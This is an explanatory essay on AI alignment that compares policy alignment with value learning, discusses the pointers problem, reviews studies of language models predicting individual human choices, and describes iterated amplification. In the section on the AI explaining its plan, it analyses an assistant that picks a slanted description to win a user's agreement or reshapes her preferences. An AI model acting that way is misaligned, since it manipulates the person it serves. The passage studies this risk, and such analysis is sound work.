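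A related objection is that if people want an AI to follow their beliefs, that wish should already be part of their utility function. A value learner that knows the function would therefore turn itself into a policy-aligned AI. Demski doubts this but isn't sure. He thinks there could be simple agents that a value learner would help without adopting their beliefs. Humans may differ from these agents if they want an AI to cooperate with them even when it calculates that doing so would serve their values less well. Nora, for instance, might care about controlling her savings as well as about their size.

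### When a person would defer to the AI

Shah's main counterexample is an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers. Perhaps it worked them out with a very complex simulation of the world and has no way to explain this to its user. The user would object to buying a ticket, because she doesn't know that the AI knows the numbers. Shah thinks the AI should buy it anyway.

Demski replied that the answer depends on whether the human considers the AI well calibrated about lottery tickets, meaning that tickets it gives a 90% chance of winning do win about 90% of the time. If she does, she will like the policy of letting it buy such tickets, and a policy-aligned AI will buy. If she thinks its beliefs about lotteries are unreliable, she has no reason to want the ticket.

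She may want the AI to buy a ticket even if she is almost certain that it doesn't know the winning numbers. Suppose a ticket costs $1, the prize is $1,000,000, and each dollar is worth the same to her. Buying is worthwhile if the chance of winning is more than one in a million. If an ordinary ticket has a one-in-ten-million chance, she only has to think there is about a one-in-a-million chance that the AI knows the numbers. But if the ticket costs $200,000, she has to think the AI's pick has more than a 20% chance of winning, so her opinion of the AI matters much more.

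The savings case shows how this kind of deference works. Suppose Nora gives the fund a 0.1 chance before she considers the assistant's opinion. She expects the assistant to favour 90% of the funds that will succeed, but isn't sure how often it favours ones that will fail. Bayes' rule gives her probability of success once the assistant favours the fund:

| Share of failing funds she expects it to favour | Her probability of success | Expected utility of moving the money |
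|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | +8.2 |
| 5% | 0.67 | +3.3 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.17 | −6.7 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −8 |

If she expects the assistant to favour fewer than one failing fund in ten, she wants it to move the money, even though she would have left the savings alone herself. She doesn't have to understand its analysis or hear about it first. The original disagreement, at −8, corresponds to the last row, where she thinks the assistant favours good and bad funds equally often, so she learns nothing from its opinion. The two approaches therefore conflict when a person thinks the AI's judgment is less reliable than the AI does, and either the person or the AI could be right.

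Demski states the general rule using a probability function P′, the beliefs that some algorithm produces. If Nora trusts P′ more than her own beliefs, she would prefer the AI to maximise her utility under P′, so the AI does so. Her trust can also be conditional. She might trust a forecasting program only if it has passed certain tests, and the AI can then check the test results before relying on the program.

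A value learner buys the lottery ticket no matter how deluded the human thinks the AI is. Demski argues that it makes no sense for people to design an AI that acts in ways they have good reason to consider unreliable. Shah read this as a complaint about an AI that fails to optimise the human's utility properly, and he summarised the post as a claim that optimising a utility function is hard even when it is the correct one.

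Demski partly agreed, because expected utility is only a substitute for utility, and with a bad prior it can be a poor one. But he didn't accept that a perfect prior would solve the problem. Even if an AI's prior exactly matched the real universe, people would have no reason to trust it, and might reasonably conclude that it was overconfident and want to shut it down. It would be aligned in his sense only if it could justify its prior in a way people could understand. Shah said that if somebody could magically build an AI with the true prior and the true utility function, he would be happy and consider the job done.

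Shah and Demski disagreed about what alignment means. Shah considered an AI aligned if it produced what people value, while Demski wanted a good argument for trusting that it had their interests in mind. They were closer in practice, since Shah didn't think anybody could build the perfect AI he described and generally favoured approaches like policy alignment for practical reasons.

Another commenter suggested a compromise. If he had to choose immediately, he would build an AI that used its own beliefs to maximise human utility, but asked for clarification whenever its choice differed too much from the one it would make under policy alignment. Nora's assistant would then move the money in routine cases and ask her when the two calculations give +8 and −8. This doesn't help on the night the fund closes, when she can't be reached, so the designer would still have to decide what the assistant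 should do without an answer.

The same commenter expected it to be easy to find cases where policy alignment itself failed. Demski agreed, though he thought such cases would be harder to find than for value learning. One can at least prove that a policy-aligned AI does what the human would want if she has coherent probabilities and utilities, but people probably don't.

### Are human beliefs worth following?

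People hold many false beliefs, and Demski partly agrees that an AI acting on those beliefs would repeat their mistakes. His main reply is that people also have beliefs about how to learn. If people would eventually accept almost any truth given enough evidence, an AI with that evidence will mostly act as if they had already accepted it. And if they trust certain machine learning algorithms more than themselves, the AI can run those algorithms and use the results.

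The answer works less well for someone whose beliefs resist evidence. If Nora is certain that every investment fund is a fraud, nothing the assistant reads will change what she wants it to do. Demski doesn't discuss such a person, but his rule doesn't let the assistant override her belief.

People's beliefs are also probably incoherent, and not only because nobody can work out all the logical consequences of what they know. For example, someone might assign different probabilities to two descriptions of the same risk. The AI would then have to decide which of that person's beliefs to treat as real and which as mistakes. Demski admits that value learning faces the same task with utilities. Under his rule, the AI doesn't need to separate beliefs from utilities, but it still faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating either of them from irrationality.

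One commenter thought that assuming coherent preferences understated the approach's advantages. He wrote that approval-seeking agents let people express preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to do something but not wanting to be forced to. Demski agreed that policy alignment might cope better than value learning when the human doesn't have a tidy utility function. He had assumed a rational human to simplify the comparison.

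Wei Dai questioned whether human priors contain anything worth preserving. He said he was very confused about what his own prior should be, and would happily change it if somebody gave him the right answers to some philosophical problems, so he didn't want an AI to learn it and use it uncritically. He thought the choice depended mostly on what probabilities are. If they measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, a more intelligent AI should work out the correct prior and use that. If they measure how much a person cares about each possible world, perhaps the AI should use that person's prior.

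Demski replied that someone as uncertain as Wei Dai should expect his beliefs to change a lot when he meets new philosophical arguments. A policy-aligned AI would account for this by acting differently after finding a convincing argument, and it might spend considerable computing power looking for one. Demski did not think this fully answered the objection. He supported policy alignment only as far as he supported UDT, "which is not entirely".

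Demski's doubt comes from logical induction, a theory of how an agent can assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them as it calculates. Such an agent's beliefs keep changing even when it observes nothing new. Demski saw no clear reason to fix the agent's beliefs, or a person's, at one moment and treat them as the permanent standard. He suspected that the solution involved how far people trust other sets of beliefs, but he had no satisfactory account of it.

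### Actions the human can't foresee

Some readers objected that policy alignment wastes the AI's intelligence. One wrote that he didn't want an AI to do what he thought he would prefer, because then he could just give it orders. He wanted it to achieve results he couldn't foresee, by methods he couldn't think up, and he wanted to judge it by how happy he was with the world afterwards.

Demski gave the same answer as for imitation learning, that the AI can still find plans people wouldn't think of. His example is a manager who can state her daily problems precisely enough for a planning program to solve them. If she trusts the program to solve a problem without causing others, the AI runs it and gives her the answers. If she expects it to exploit flaws in how she stated the problem, the AI doesn't use it. Demski was not fully satisfied with this, because the manager may easily be wrong about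 which programs to trust.

Another commenter asked how the AI would justify giving an answer. Suppose the manager wants the best roster for forty employees, and the AI finds it. If the action is described as "tell her the right answer", she will want the AI to take it. But the AI has to show her one particular roster, and by her present beliefs that roster is very unlikely to be the best, so an AI acting on her beliefs shouldn't show it. If designers let the AI use the broader description, the commenter saw nothing to prevent "do the right thing" from counting as an action too, which would bring back the strong optimisation of utility that Demski wanted to avoid. Demski said he would try to write a proof that the AI could do what he had claimed.

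His rule offers a partial reply, since it evaluates an action together with the state in which the AI takes it. The manager can consider the case where a program she trusts returns a certain roster and the AI shows it to her. She then has good reason to think the roster is right, although she would have given it almost no chance on its own. She has no such reason to trust an unspecified procedure for doing the right thing, because it has no track record. But this reply assumes she can understand the AI's epistemic state, which may be much too complicated for her.

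Demski lists as a separate problem that the policy is too big. An AI's evidence may be an enormous stream of data, some of it incomprehensible to humans. Nora has no view about what her assistant should do after receiving one particular sequence of ten billion market records, so the formula requires a probability she has never formed. Demski suggests that the AI should instead choose between compact, abstract descriptions of its policy. Nora can have an opinion about a rule such as "compare the fees and choose the cheapest fund", even if she could never read the data the assistant applies it to.

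He isn't entirely satisfied with this either. A policy written as a short computer program could still be impossible for people to understand. And nobody has explained what it means to represent a policy correctly in terms people can understand. A simple description might leave out the part they would object to.

### When the human and the AI use different concepts

The value-learning formula multiplies P_R(s) by U_H(s) for every state of the world. This makes sense only if the human's utility function can assign a number to the states that the AI's model describes. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that the utility function often can't do this, because human values depend on things in the human's own model of the world.

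People care about trees, cars and whether other people are happy. In their models, these are latent variables, which they can't observe directly and have to infer. Someone who is smiling, for example, might be miserable. People also care about the real state of these things, not just their own estimates of it. Someone may want a person who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even without ever finding out. People can even care about strangers they will never think of, because a person can choose well without calculating her whole utility, as long as she knows how the things she can affect would change it.

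Some latent variables may not correspond to anything real. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants ghosts to actually be happy, so making her believe that they are wouldn't be enough. But an AI with an accurate model of the world has no variable for ghosts, so her utility function has nothing to evaluate. If the AI uses her model instead, it may make bad predictions. Other concepts, such as "tree", don't have this problem. Trees share a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different model could discover that studying one tree helps to predict others. We lack a general way to tell which human concepts have a counterpart in the AI's model, and what the counterpart is.

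The pointers problem gives policy alignment a clear advantage, because both the probabilities and the utilities in its formula come from the human and therefore use the same concepts. The disadvantage is that the AI depends on her model. Wentworth makes this point about AIs that ask people to rank possible actions, which he considers as an alternative to an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds. People won't notice a genocide that the pictures don't show, so the AI may learn that they only mind mass killings that appear in the news. Ranking actions avoids this, but people can't work out all the effects of an action, and their models may predict those effects wrongly. Some actions may not fit into their models at all, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into those of premodern thinkers. Wentworth says the pointers problem doesn't apply to AIs that purely mimic humans. He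 thinks their difficulties are mostly unrelated to it and come largely from human shortcomings.

Demski returned to the subject in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), using depression as his example. People talk about depression as a single condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose people could only think of it as one condition, while an AI understood all the interacting problems but had no variable for depression. The AI should be able to use its more detailed knowledge to treat people better. It shouldn't simply adopt their cruder model, and it certainly shouldn't aim to convince them that depression has been cured.

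Wentworth suggested translating as faithfully as possible between the two models. Demski replied that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should recognise the failure rather than use the best available one. He preferred to start with what the people who want help believe about the AI. They can watch how it treats patients, examine its design and consider whether it is trying to fool them. They may then come to believe that its estimates track depression better than their own. Similarly, people might trust a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression more than themselves to judge how depressed a friend was.

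The AI would then maximise human values using models that, according to human beliefs, track what people care about. Wentworth welcomed this idea and said he had reached a similar conclusion. The idea extends the deference in Nora's case from forecasts to concepts. Nora can find out whether her trust was justified, because the fund will eventually succeed or fail. But if depression isn't a single thing, there may be no hidden fact against which to check the AI's estimates. Demski accepts that people have to decide what would count as a more accurate account of depression.

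He also wants people to judge the AI's estimates against the true level of depression, as they understand it, rather than against their own estimates, which an AI could match by misleading them. Policy alignment doesn't strictly require either kind of match, since people can expect a policy to do good without believing that the AI tracks every variable they care about. For example, a new treatment programme might have an excellent record even if nobody could say how its categories related to depression. Demski later thought he had put too much emphasis on beliefs in 2018. This emphasis made it easy to picture an AI with the same concepts as people but more accurate beliefs, which seems an obvious improvement.

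People may sometimes distrust how they would react to learning that a concept is wrong. Demski adapts the ghost example to a person who tries to please the ghosts of her ancestors and bases much of her morality on this, including her honesty and her refusal to murder relatives. If she learned that there were no ghosts, she might keep those values without the explanation. She might give them up and keep only pleasures that never depended on ghosts, such as beauty and dancing. Or she might try to work out which values she would have had anyway.

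Even if an AI could predict her reaction, it would not know whether she would endorse that reaction. Demski says she needs philosophical help because she wouldn't currently trust herself to know what was right in a world without ghosts. One commenter found the case contrived, since most of a person's values wouldn't depend on a single mistaken concept and would still guide her. That is probably true of ghosts for most people, but it is less obvious for concepts such as happiness or personal identity, on which many more of their values depend.

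## How well can a person's choices be predicted?

An AI has to predict Nora whether it aims at what she would do, what she would approve of, or what she would want given her beliefs. Researchers have recently tested such predictions on a large scale, mostly by having language models forecast survey answers and choices in laboratory experiments. The models predict fairly well what people in general will choose, but they are much worse at predicting how one person will differ from the rest, especially on questions unlike those in their data.

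### Predicting the next choice in an experiment

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata et al., *Nature*, 2025) presents Centaur, a version of the open language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on 160 psychology experiments written out as text. The data contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in tasks such as choosing between slot machines, memorising letters and comparing lotteries. Given the instructions and everything that has happened to a participant so far, Centaur predicts which key the participant will press next.

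The score is the negative log-likelihood. A model that gave probability p to the choice the person made scores −ln p, and the researchers average this over all choices. Lower is better: a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22 and a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. A confident mistake raises the score sharply. On participants outside the training data, Centaur averaged 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and specialised models from the psychology literature 0.56. Centaur therefore typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. It did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

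Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from its training data. The smallest change was a new story for a familiar task, with magic carpets in place of spaceships. They also added a third option to a two-option task, and tested logical reasoning, which they had excluded from the training data. Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama in all three tests.

Critics doubt that Centaur learned what the experiments were about. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. A model that followed the instructions would have predicted J throughout. On the four tasks that Centaur predicts best, it still predicted the participants' real choices better than the specialised models did. Even when Liu and Ding left only the sequence of past choices, Centaur did better than those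 models on two of the four tasks. It did worse after every change than with the original text, so it does use the context, but a good part of its success seems to come from patterns such as how often people repeat a choice. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reaches a similar conclusion, and reports that Centaur does worse than the specialised models on some tasks when it can't see past choices.

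Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Someone who only wants to predict behaviour could accept that. The shortcut is still a problem, because an AI acting in Nora's place has no running record of her choices in the situation at hand and has to produce the whole sequence itself.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether Centaur behaves like people when it plays by itself, as well as predicting their choices. In one task, one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and after 50 rounds they swap. A model that predicts "same as last time" is right in most rounds, because players rarely switch, but if it plays by itself it stays with the first machine long after the swap. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices well in this task but adapted only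 weakly when it played alone, and in some runs it never switched. In another task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Namazova and colleagues found no such difference in Centaur's own play. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people in the same task and earned similar scores, so a model can match people on these overall measures without adjusting its exploration as they do. Centaur also predicted people's choices less well than a specialised model on a card-sorting test from outside its training data. These failures are separate from the small errors that build up when an imitator acts for a long time, though the two can occur together.

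### The average person and this person

Centaur's only information about a participant is that participant's choices in the experiment. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data omit individual differences such as age and personality. Other researchers use a language model and a detailed record of one person to predict that person's answers to new questions, and they call the result a digital twin.

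*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset by Olivier Toubia and colleagues, contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. Digital twins built from it, which are language models simulating each person, predicted people's answers to further questions with about 72% accuracy. People didn't always give the same answers when asked those questions twice, and the twins' accuracy was 88% of people's own consistency.

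Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited people from this dataset to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their attitude to hiring algorithms or their willingness to share a news article. They scored the twins in two ways:

- **Accuracy** is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.
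- **Correlation** measures, for one outcome at a time, whether the people who gave higher answers than others also have twins that gave higher answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly better than the 0.734 scored by a model with no information about the person, and random answers score 0.629. These scores are high because most answers lie near the middle of the range people give, so a forecast of the typical answer is rarely far off. Forecasting the typical answer doesn't raise the correlation, which increases with more information but stays low. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. The twins did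 better on group averages, missing the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from averaging ten people's answers.

Correlations can mislead too if researchers calculate them across questions. Suppose a survey asks people to rate ice cream and liver. If a program predicts that everyone will rate ice cream high and liver low, its predictions will correlate well with most people's answers, but it can't identify the respondent who loves liver.

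*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared language models with a simple rule that predicts each person will give the average of other people's answers to the same question. The rule scored higher than the models in all four datasets. On the paper's reconstruction of the original *Twin-2K-500* test, the average answer reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, and the digital twins reached 89.0%. The rule needs other people's answers to the question, which the twins didn't have, so it isn't a practical alternative for new questions. But its results show that a method can score highly without any knowledge of the individual.

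### Why inconsistency sets a ceiling

If Nora answers the same question differently two weeks later for no particular reason, no model could have predicted the change. A test of prediction should allow for this inconsistency, which researchers measure by asking people the same questions twice.

Ahn and colleagues used repeated answers to divide up what makes a person differ from the average. Suppose people rate a carbon tax at 50 out of 100 on average and Nora gives it 80. Of the 30 points between them, perhaps 5 are there because she rates most things highly, 15 because she particularly likes carbon taxes, and 10 because of her mood that day. Across 49 questions in *Twin-2K-500*, the variation in people's differences from the average split as follows:

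| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| The person's general tendency to answer high or low | 6.4% |
| The person's lasting views on the particular question | 54.8% |
| Changes between the two occasions | 38.8% |

The lasting parts add up to 61.2% of the variation, which is the most that any prediction could explain if the random changes are unrelated to the predictions. The language model explained 5.28%, about 9% of that maximum. It recovered about a third of people's general tendencies but only a tenth of their lasting views on particular questions. The same people's earlier answers recovered 58% of those views, despite containing random variation of their own, so most of what the model missed was predictable.

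The retest score is a benchmark for simple accuracy, but a predictor can exceed it. If Nora answers yes to a question 80% of the time, at random, two of her answers will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, while always predicting yes will be right 80% of the time. A predictor may also exceed an estimated ceiling by using information that the estimate leaves out. Binz and colleagues could estimate a ceiling for two of their experiments, and Centaur exceeded it in both, which they attributed to its use of context.

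### What a two-hour interview adds

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging results. Its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from 2026. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money, then did both again two weeks later. The researchers gave the model different records of each person and asked it to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. They removed the tested questions and any close equivalents from the records.

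| Method | Exact answers predicted |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Here the model clearly learned something about individuals. With the interview and survey together, its accuracy rose two thirds of the way from the level achieved by guessing the most common answer to the level of people's own consistency. A simulation based on demographics agreed more often with a simulation of no particular person than with the person it was meant to represent. A simulation based on the interview and survey agreed more often with the person.

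The results were different for economic games such as the dictator game, in which a player decides how much money to share with somebody else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations missed people's choices by 0.27 to 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28, and people's own later choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Knowing far more about a person therefore made no measurable difference to the predictions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they behave when money or reputation is involved.

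The match between the record and the questions probably does more than the newer model to explain why these simulations did better on attitudes than the twins in Peng and colleagues' new studies. Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better on those studies than the older GPT-4.1. An interview about somebody's life and opinions states the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and gives a basis for guessing about four in ten more. Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern in *Twin-2K-500*. Lasting personal views that the model recovered accounted for 13.4% of the variation on ten questions about support for policies but only 0.4% on 29 questions about other things, although people's views were about equally stable in both sets.

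The records also contain more useful information than the language models extract from them. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on some participants' records and answers to each question, then used it to predict other participants' answers. It explained 15.35% of the variation in *Twin-2K-500*, almost three times as much as the language model. But it had to be trained on many people's answers to the same question it was predicting.

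A record of what Nora did when she faced similar investments is likely to predict her choices about her savings better than a personality test or a list of her opinions. An assistant that manages her money may well have such a record. It can also make some important predictions without knowing her individually. Christiano argues that even a vague model of people would predict that they object to being killed. His argument relies on an answer nearly everyone shares, and current models predict shared answers best.

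### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The gains from training a model on human answers may not carry over to new experiments. Ahn and colleagues tested a model that its developers had trained on 170 social science experiments, with 40 others held out. It explained 7.57% of individual variation in the training experiments and 0.73% in the held-out ones, where a language model without this training explained 1.77%. A second version, trained to prefer people's real answers over alternatives, did better than the first on the held-out experiments, but only about as well as the model without this training.

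In two other datasets, the models recovered less of people's views on particular questions after training. In one of these, training also increased the spread of the simulated answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%. Simulated answers can therefore become more realistic as a group while matching the individual people less accurately.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for a model called Chiron. The researchers trained Chiron to estimate psychological traits from what a person has written or answered, to predict answers they had withheld from that person's record, and to reproduce the published results of experiments. In one example, Chiron is given a person's views on family and work and must predict whether that person thinks cheating on taxes is justifiable. Its average accuracy across 29 areas was 0.504,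 against 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. The test covered new people, and four of the areas were left out of Chiron's training on the prediction task.

This substantial improvement suggests that poor transfer isn't inevitable. However, the figures come from Chiron's developers, who compare it with other language models rather than with the average answer or with people's own consistency. Most of the "behaviour" in the test is also questionnaire answers. The four new areas are personality and interest questionnaires, which resemble the training data more closely than a decision about Nora's savings does.

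### Choices nobody has made

In all these studies, people made choices that the researchers could compare with the predictions. An AI will often face situations that no person has faced. Suppose Nora's assistant receives ten thousand price records and has one second to decide whether to sell. Nora has never made such a decision and couldn't, because she can't read that fast. A model of Nora will still produce a prediction, but there is no choice of hers to check it against.

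Someone can sometimes create the missing choice, for example by actually offering Nora a fund. Asking her what she would do is easier but less reliable, because her answer may reflect how she sees herself rather than how she would act with money at stake.

The designer has to describe a hypothetical Nora to predict the one-second decision. If she has time to read all the records while the market stands still, she may get lost in the figures and do nothing. If she sees only a one-page summary, she may sell because it mentions a sharp fall. If she has spent a year learning to trade, she may buy, but that year could also change her attitude to risk, so it is unclear how far she still speaks for the real Nora. All three versions are consistent with everything the real Nora has done. More data about her past would make each prediction more reliable, but it wouldn't tell the designer which one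 to use.

Tests on unfamiliar questions provide indirect evidence. If a model has repeatedly predicted kinds of choices missing from its training data, there is some reason to trust its predictions on questions somewhat further from that data. But these tests only use questions that people were able to answer, so they don't directly measure how well the model predicts choices in the cases at issue, where people can't answer.

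### Which choices count as mistakes?

A perfect prediction of what Nora would do also includes her mistakes. She might mistype an account number, panic after a bad headline, or sign a contract because the salesman was charming. She would presumably want her assistant to leave these out. The usual proposal is to correct her actual policy by asking what she would choose if she had more time, had more information, or weren't influenced by the wording of the question. The result would be her preferred policy, but different corrections can produce different policies.

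Suppose a bank that holds $60,000 of Nora's savings collapses, and she has to choose between two settlements. Plan A pays her $20,000. Plan B has a one-in-three chance of paying the full $60,000 and otherwise pays nothing. One letter describes A as saving $20,000 and B as a chance to save everything, and she chooses A. Another letter describes the same plans as a certain loss of $40,000 and a chance to lose nothing, and she chooses B. Psychologists call this a framing effect. People often take the safe option when the choice is described in terms of gains, and gamble when it is described in terms of losses.

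A model that predicts both of these choices represents Nora's actual policy perfectly, but the assistant still can't use it to decide what to do. The assistant has a table of payouts and no letter. To predict what Nora would choose, it has to put the table into words, and its wording determines which choice the model predicts.

Correcting her policy doesn't remove the difficulty. She might respond to the corrections like this:

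| Correction | Nora's choice |
|---|---|
| A week to think about the "saving" letter | A |
| A week to think about the "loss" letter | B |
| Both letters side by side | A, because she decides that the word "loss" alarmed her |
| Only the final balances, with no mention of gains or losses | A, because $20,000 looks good next to nothing |
| The final balances, together with her old balance of $60,000 | B, because $20,000 now looks like a defeat |
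| The news that her roof needs repairs costing $50,000 | B, because only the full sum would pay for them |

The roof is an ordinary reason to change her mind, and most people would want the assistant to take it into account. The other rows are harder to judge. Removing all the framing would not be neutral, because somebody has to decide whether her old balance is relevant information or part of the frame.

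Nora's choices fit several accounts of her. She may be cautious, and gambled because of the "loss" letter. She may be willing to take risks, and settled because the "saving" letter made a poor settlement look attractive. Or she may care about avoiding losses for its own sake, in which case neither choice was an error. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating a person's goals from her irrationality. Designers can ignore it if the AI copies Nora's actual choices, but not if they want the AI to leave out her mistakes.

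Simulations of people can also make such corrections without anyone intending them. In Park and colleagues' economic games, the simulated players came closer than the real ones to the choices that earn the most money. Richer information about the participants didn't change this tendency, which researchers call "hyper-rationality", and additional training made the simulated players give too much instead. A person who shares money with a stranger hasn't necessarily made a mistake, but an assistant that predicted a selfish choice would have corrected her generosity as if it were one.

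Designers could let Nora choose the correction herself. She might say that she trusts her judgement most when she has seen both letters. That would be useful evidence, but her answer is also a choice, and it could depend on how the assistant describes the alternatives or which argument she hears first. The assistant could also run several reasonable corrections and compare the results. If the results all match, it doesn't matter which correction is right. If they differ, as they do about the settlement, the assistant can't use its model of Nora to make the decision for her, however accurate that model is.

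## Can an AI that follows human choices do better than humans?

In the comments on *Policy Alignment*, Rohin Shah told Demski that an AI that copies a person's policy, or follows the policy she would approve of, won't exceed human intelligence, "which seems like a pretty big problem". He asked how a policy-aligned AI could do better than people at anything, since it can't rely on better forecasts the way a value learner does. Shah also replied to the suggestion that the AI could explain its plan and win her agreement. He said the explanation would change her beliefs, so the AI would be aligned to "a thing that I can manipulate".

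An AI that decides only as well as a human can still work faster and do more. If an accountant needs four hours for a tax return, a copy of the accountant running a hundred times faster could do it in under two and a half minutes, and a thousand copies could do a thousand returns in that time. But they would all make the accountant's mistakes. Shah's objection is about the quality of each decision, and there are three main ways to improve that without switching to value learning.

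### Searching further by the person's own standards

Demski's first answer is that the AI can find plans the person lacks the computing power to work out. Suppose Nora has to choose five funds out of forty, and has firm opinions about fees, risk and overlap between funds. There are 658,008 combinations, so checking one a minute for eight hours a day would take her almost four years. Her assistant could score them all in seconds and recommend one she would never have found, without making any forecasts of its own.

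This works best when the person's beliefs already imply the answer and she only lacks the time to work it out. For example, someone who knows the rules of chess has enough information, in principle, to find the best move in any position, so an AI that searches on her behalf can play far better than she does. But searching won't show whether a fund manager is a fraud if neither Nora's beliefs nor the assistant's evidence bears on it.

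One commenter thought the approach had no chance of working because a policy is "a grosser instrument" than the values behind it. The commenter expected it to suffer even more than value learning from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimises for it. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose Nora's true ratings of the combinations follow a bell curve, and the assistant's estimates contain independent errors that vary just as much. The combination with the highest estimate would typically be about 3.4 standard deviations better than average by her true ratings, compared with 4.8 if the estimates were perfect. The search is still very useful, although the assistant considerably overrates its choice. But a few enormous errors could cancel the benefit, which was Ryan Carey's worry about searching for the highest rating.

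### Relying on a method the person trusts more than herself

The second answer is deference, as when Nora wants her assistant to act on its own forecasts. Deference can raise the limit considerably. A Go player who has watched a program win a thousand games will want to play its next move even if it looks like a blunder to her. She might reject a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 if she had to judge it on its merits, but she would accept the rule "play whatever this program recommends".

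So where people can measure results, the AI can be as good as the best method they can test. Chess and weather forecasting provide plenty of results to test against, but Nora has only one retirement, and she won't know how it went until thirty years after she gets the advice.

### When the AI explains its plan

Without a track record, the assistant could try to persuade Nora by explaining its reasons. Suppose an accurate description of the fund would win her agreement 60% of the time, and a slanted one 95% of the time. If the assistant's goal is her agreement afterwards, it will choose the slanted description, which is the problem Shah had in mind.

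Demski's formula avoids this in simple cases because it evaluates each action by the beliefs Nora has before she hears anything. She wants the accurate description at that point, since she expects it to change her mind mainly when the fund is good. Another commenter noted that the AI has to evaluate actions this way. If it used her future preferences, it would do best by changing her until she was satisfied with whatever it did.

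The formula is harder to apply when no description is plainly slanted. The assistant may have read thousands of documents about the fund, and any summary short enough for Nora will leave out almost everything in them. Two accurate summaries can lead her to opposite conclusions. The assistant can infer from her present beliefs that it shouldn't deceive her, but she has no opinion about which of ten thousand facts it should mention. The more the assistant knows that she doesn't, the more her approval depends on which facts it selects, so the formula only partly resolves Shah's worry.

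### Amplifying the person

A participant in the same discussion suggested a third way past the limit. In this scheme, the person whose choices the AI follows gets help from other AIs, and the resulting system could become very good at chess or Go. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call it iterated amplification. They designed it for tasks that are too complicated for a person to demonstrate or judge directly. It works like this:

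1. Train a model to answer small questions as the person would.
2. Give the person a harder question. She divides it into smaller ones, passes each to a copy of the model, and combines the answers. This is the amplification step.
3. Train a new model to produce the combined answer directly, without the person or the copies. This is known as distillation.
4. Replace the old model with the new one and return to step 2 with harder questions.

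Suppose there are 64 boxes, each containing a slip of paper with the number of another box, and a person wants to know where she would end up if she started at a certain box and followed the slips for 64 steps. The first model can follow one slip. The person knows only that a long path consists of two shorter ones, so in every round she only splits a path in half, asking one copy of the model where the first half ends and another where the second half leads from there. After one round of training, the model can take two steps at once, after two rounds four, and after six rounds all 64.

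Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, including a version of this one, using a simple program in place of a person. They also trained a model to predict how the program would divide questions and combine answers, so that they didn't have to run it every time. The system learned the tasks with at most a modest slowdown compared with a model trained on correct answers, although nobody gave it correct answers to the hard questions. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei called the work preliminary and said they expected later versions to use feedback from people.

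A later OpenAI experiment, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu et al., 2021), did use people. Wu and colleagues trained a language model to summarise short passages of a novel, then to summarise the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. The people supervising it only had to judge one short piece at a time. Readers who knew the books rated the results on a seven-point scale. About 5% of the summaries scored 6, the typical score for summaries written by people, and about 15% scored 5. Breaking up the task let people supervise work they didn't have time to check as a whole, but the summaries produced by the 2021 models were usually much worse than a person's.

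*What is Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA)?* describes each new tier of agents as better than the group that trained it, "while remaining aligned". That is only possible if errors don't build up. If the first model misreads 1% of slips, a journey of 64 steps ends in the right box only about 53% of the time, even if every later training step is perfect. The person can ask three copies to read each slip and accept the majority's answer. If the copies' mistakes are independent, this raises the success rate to about 98%. But copies of the same model often make the same mistakes, which voting doesn't correct.

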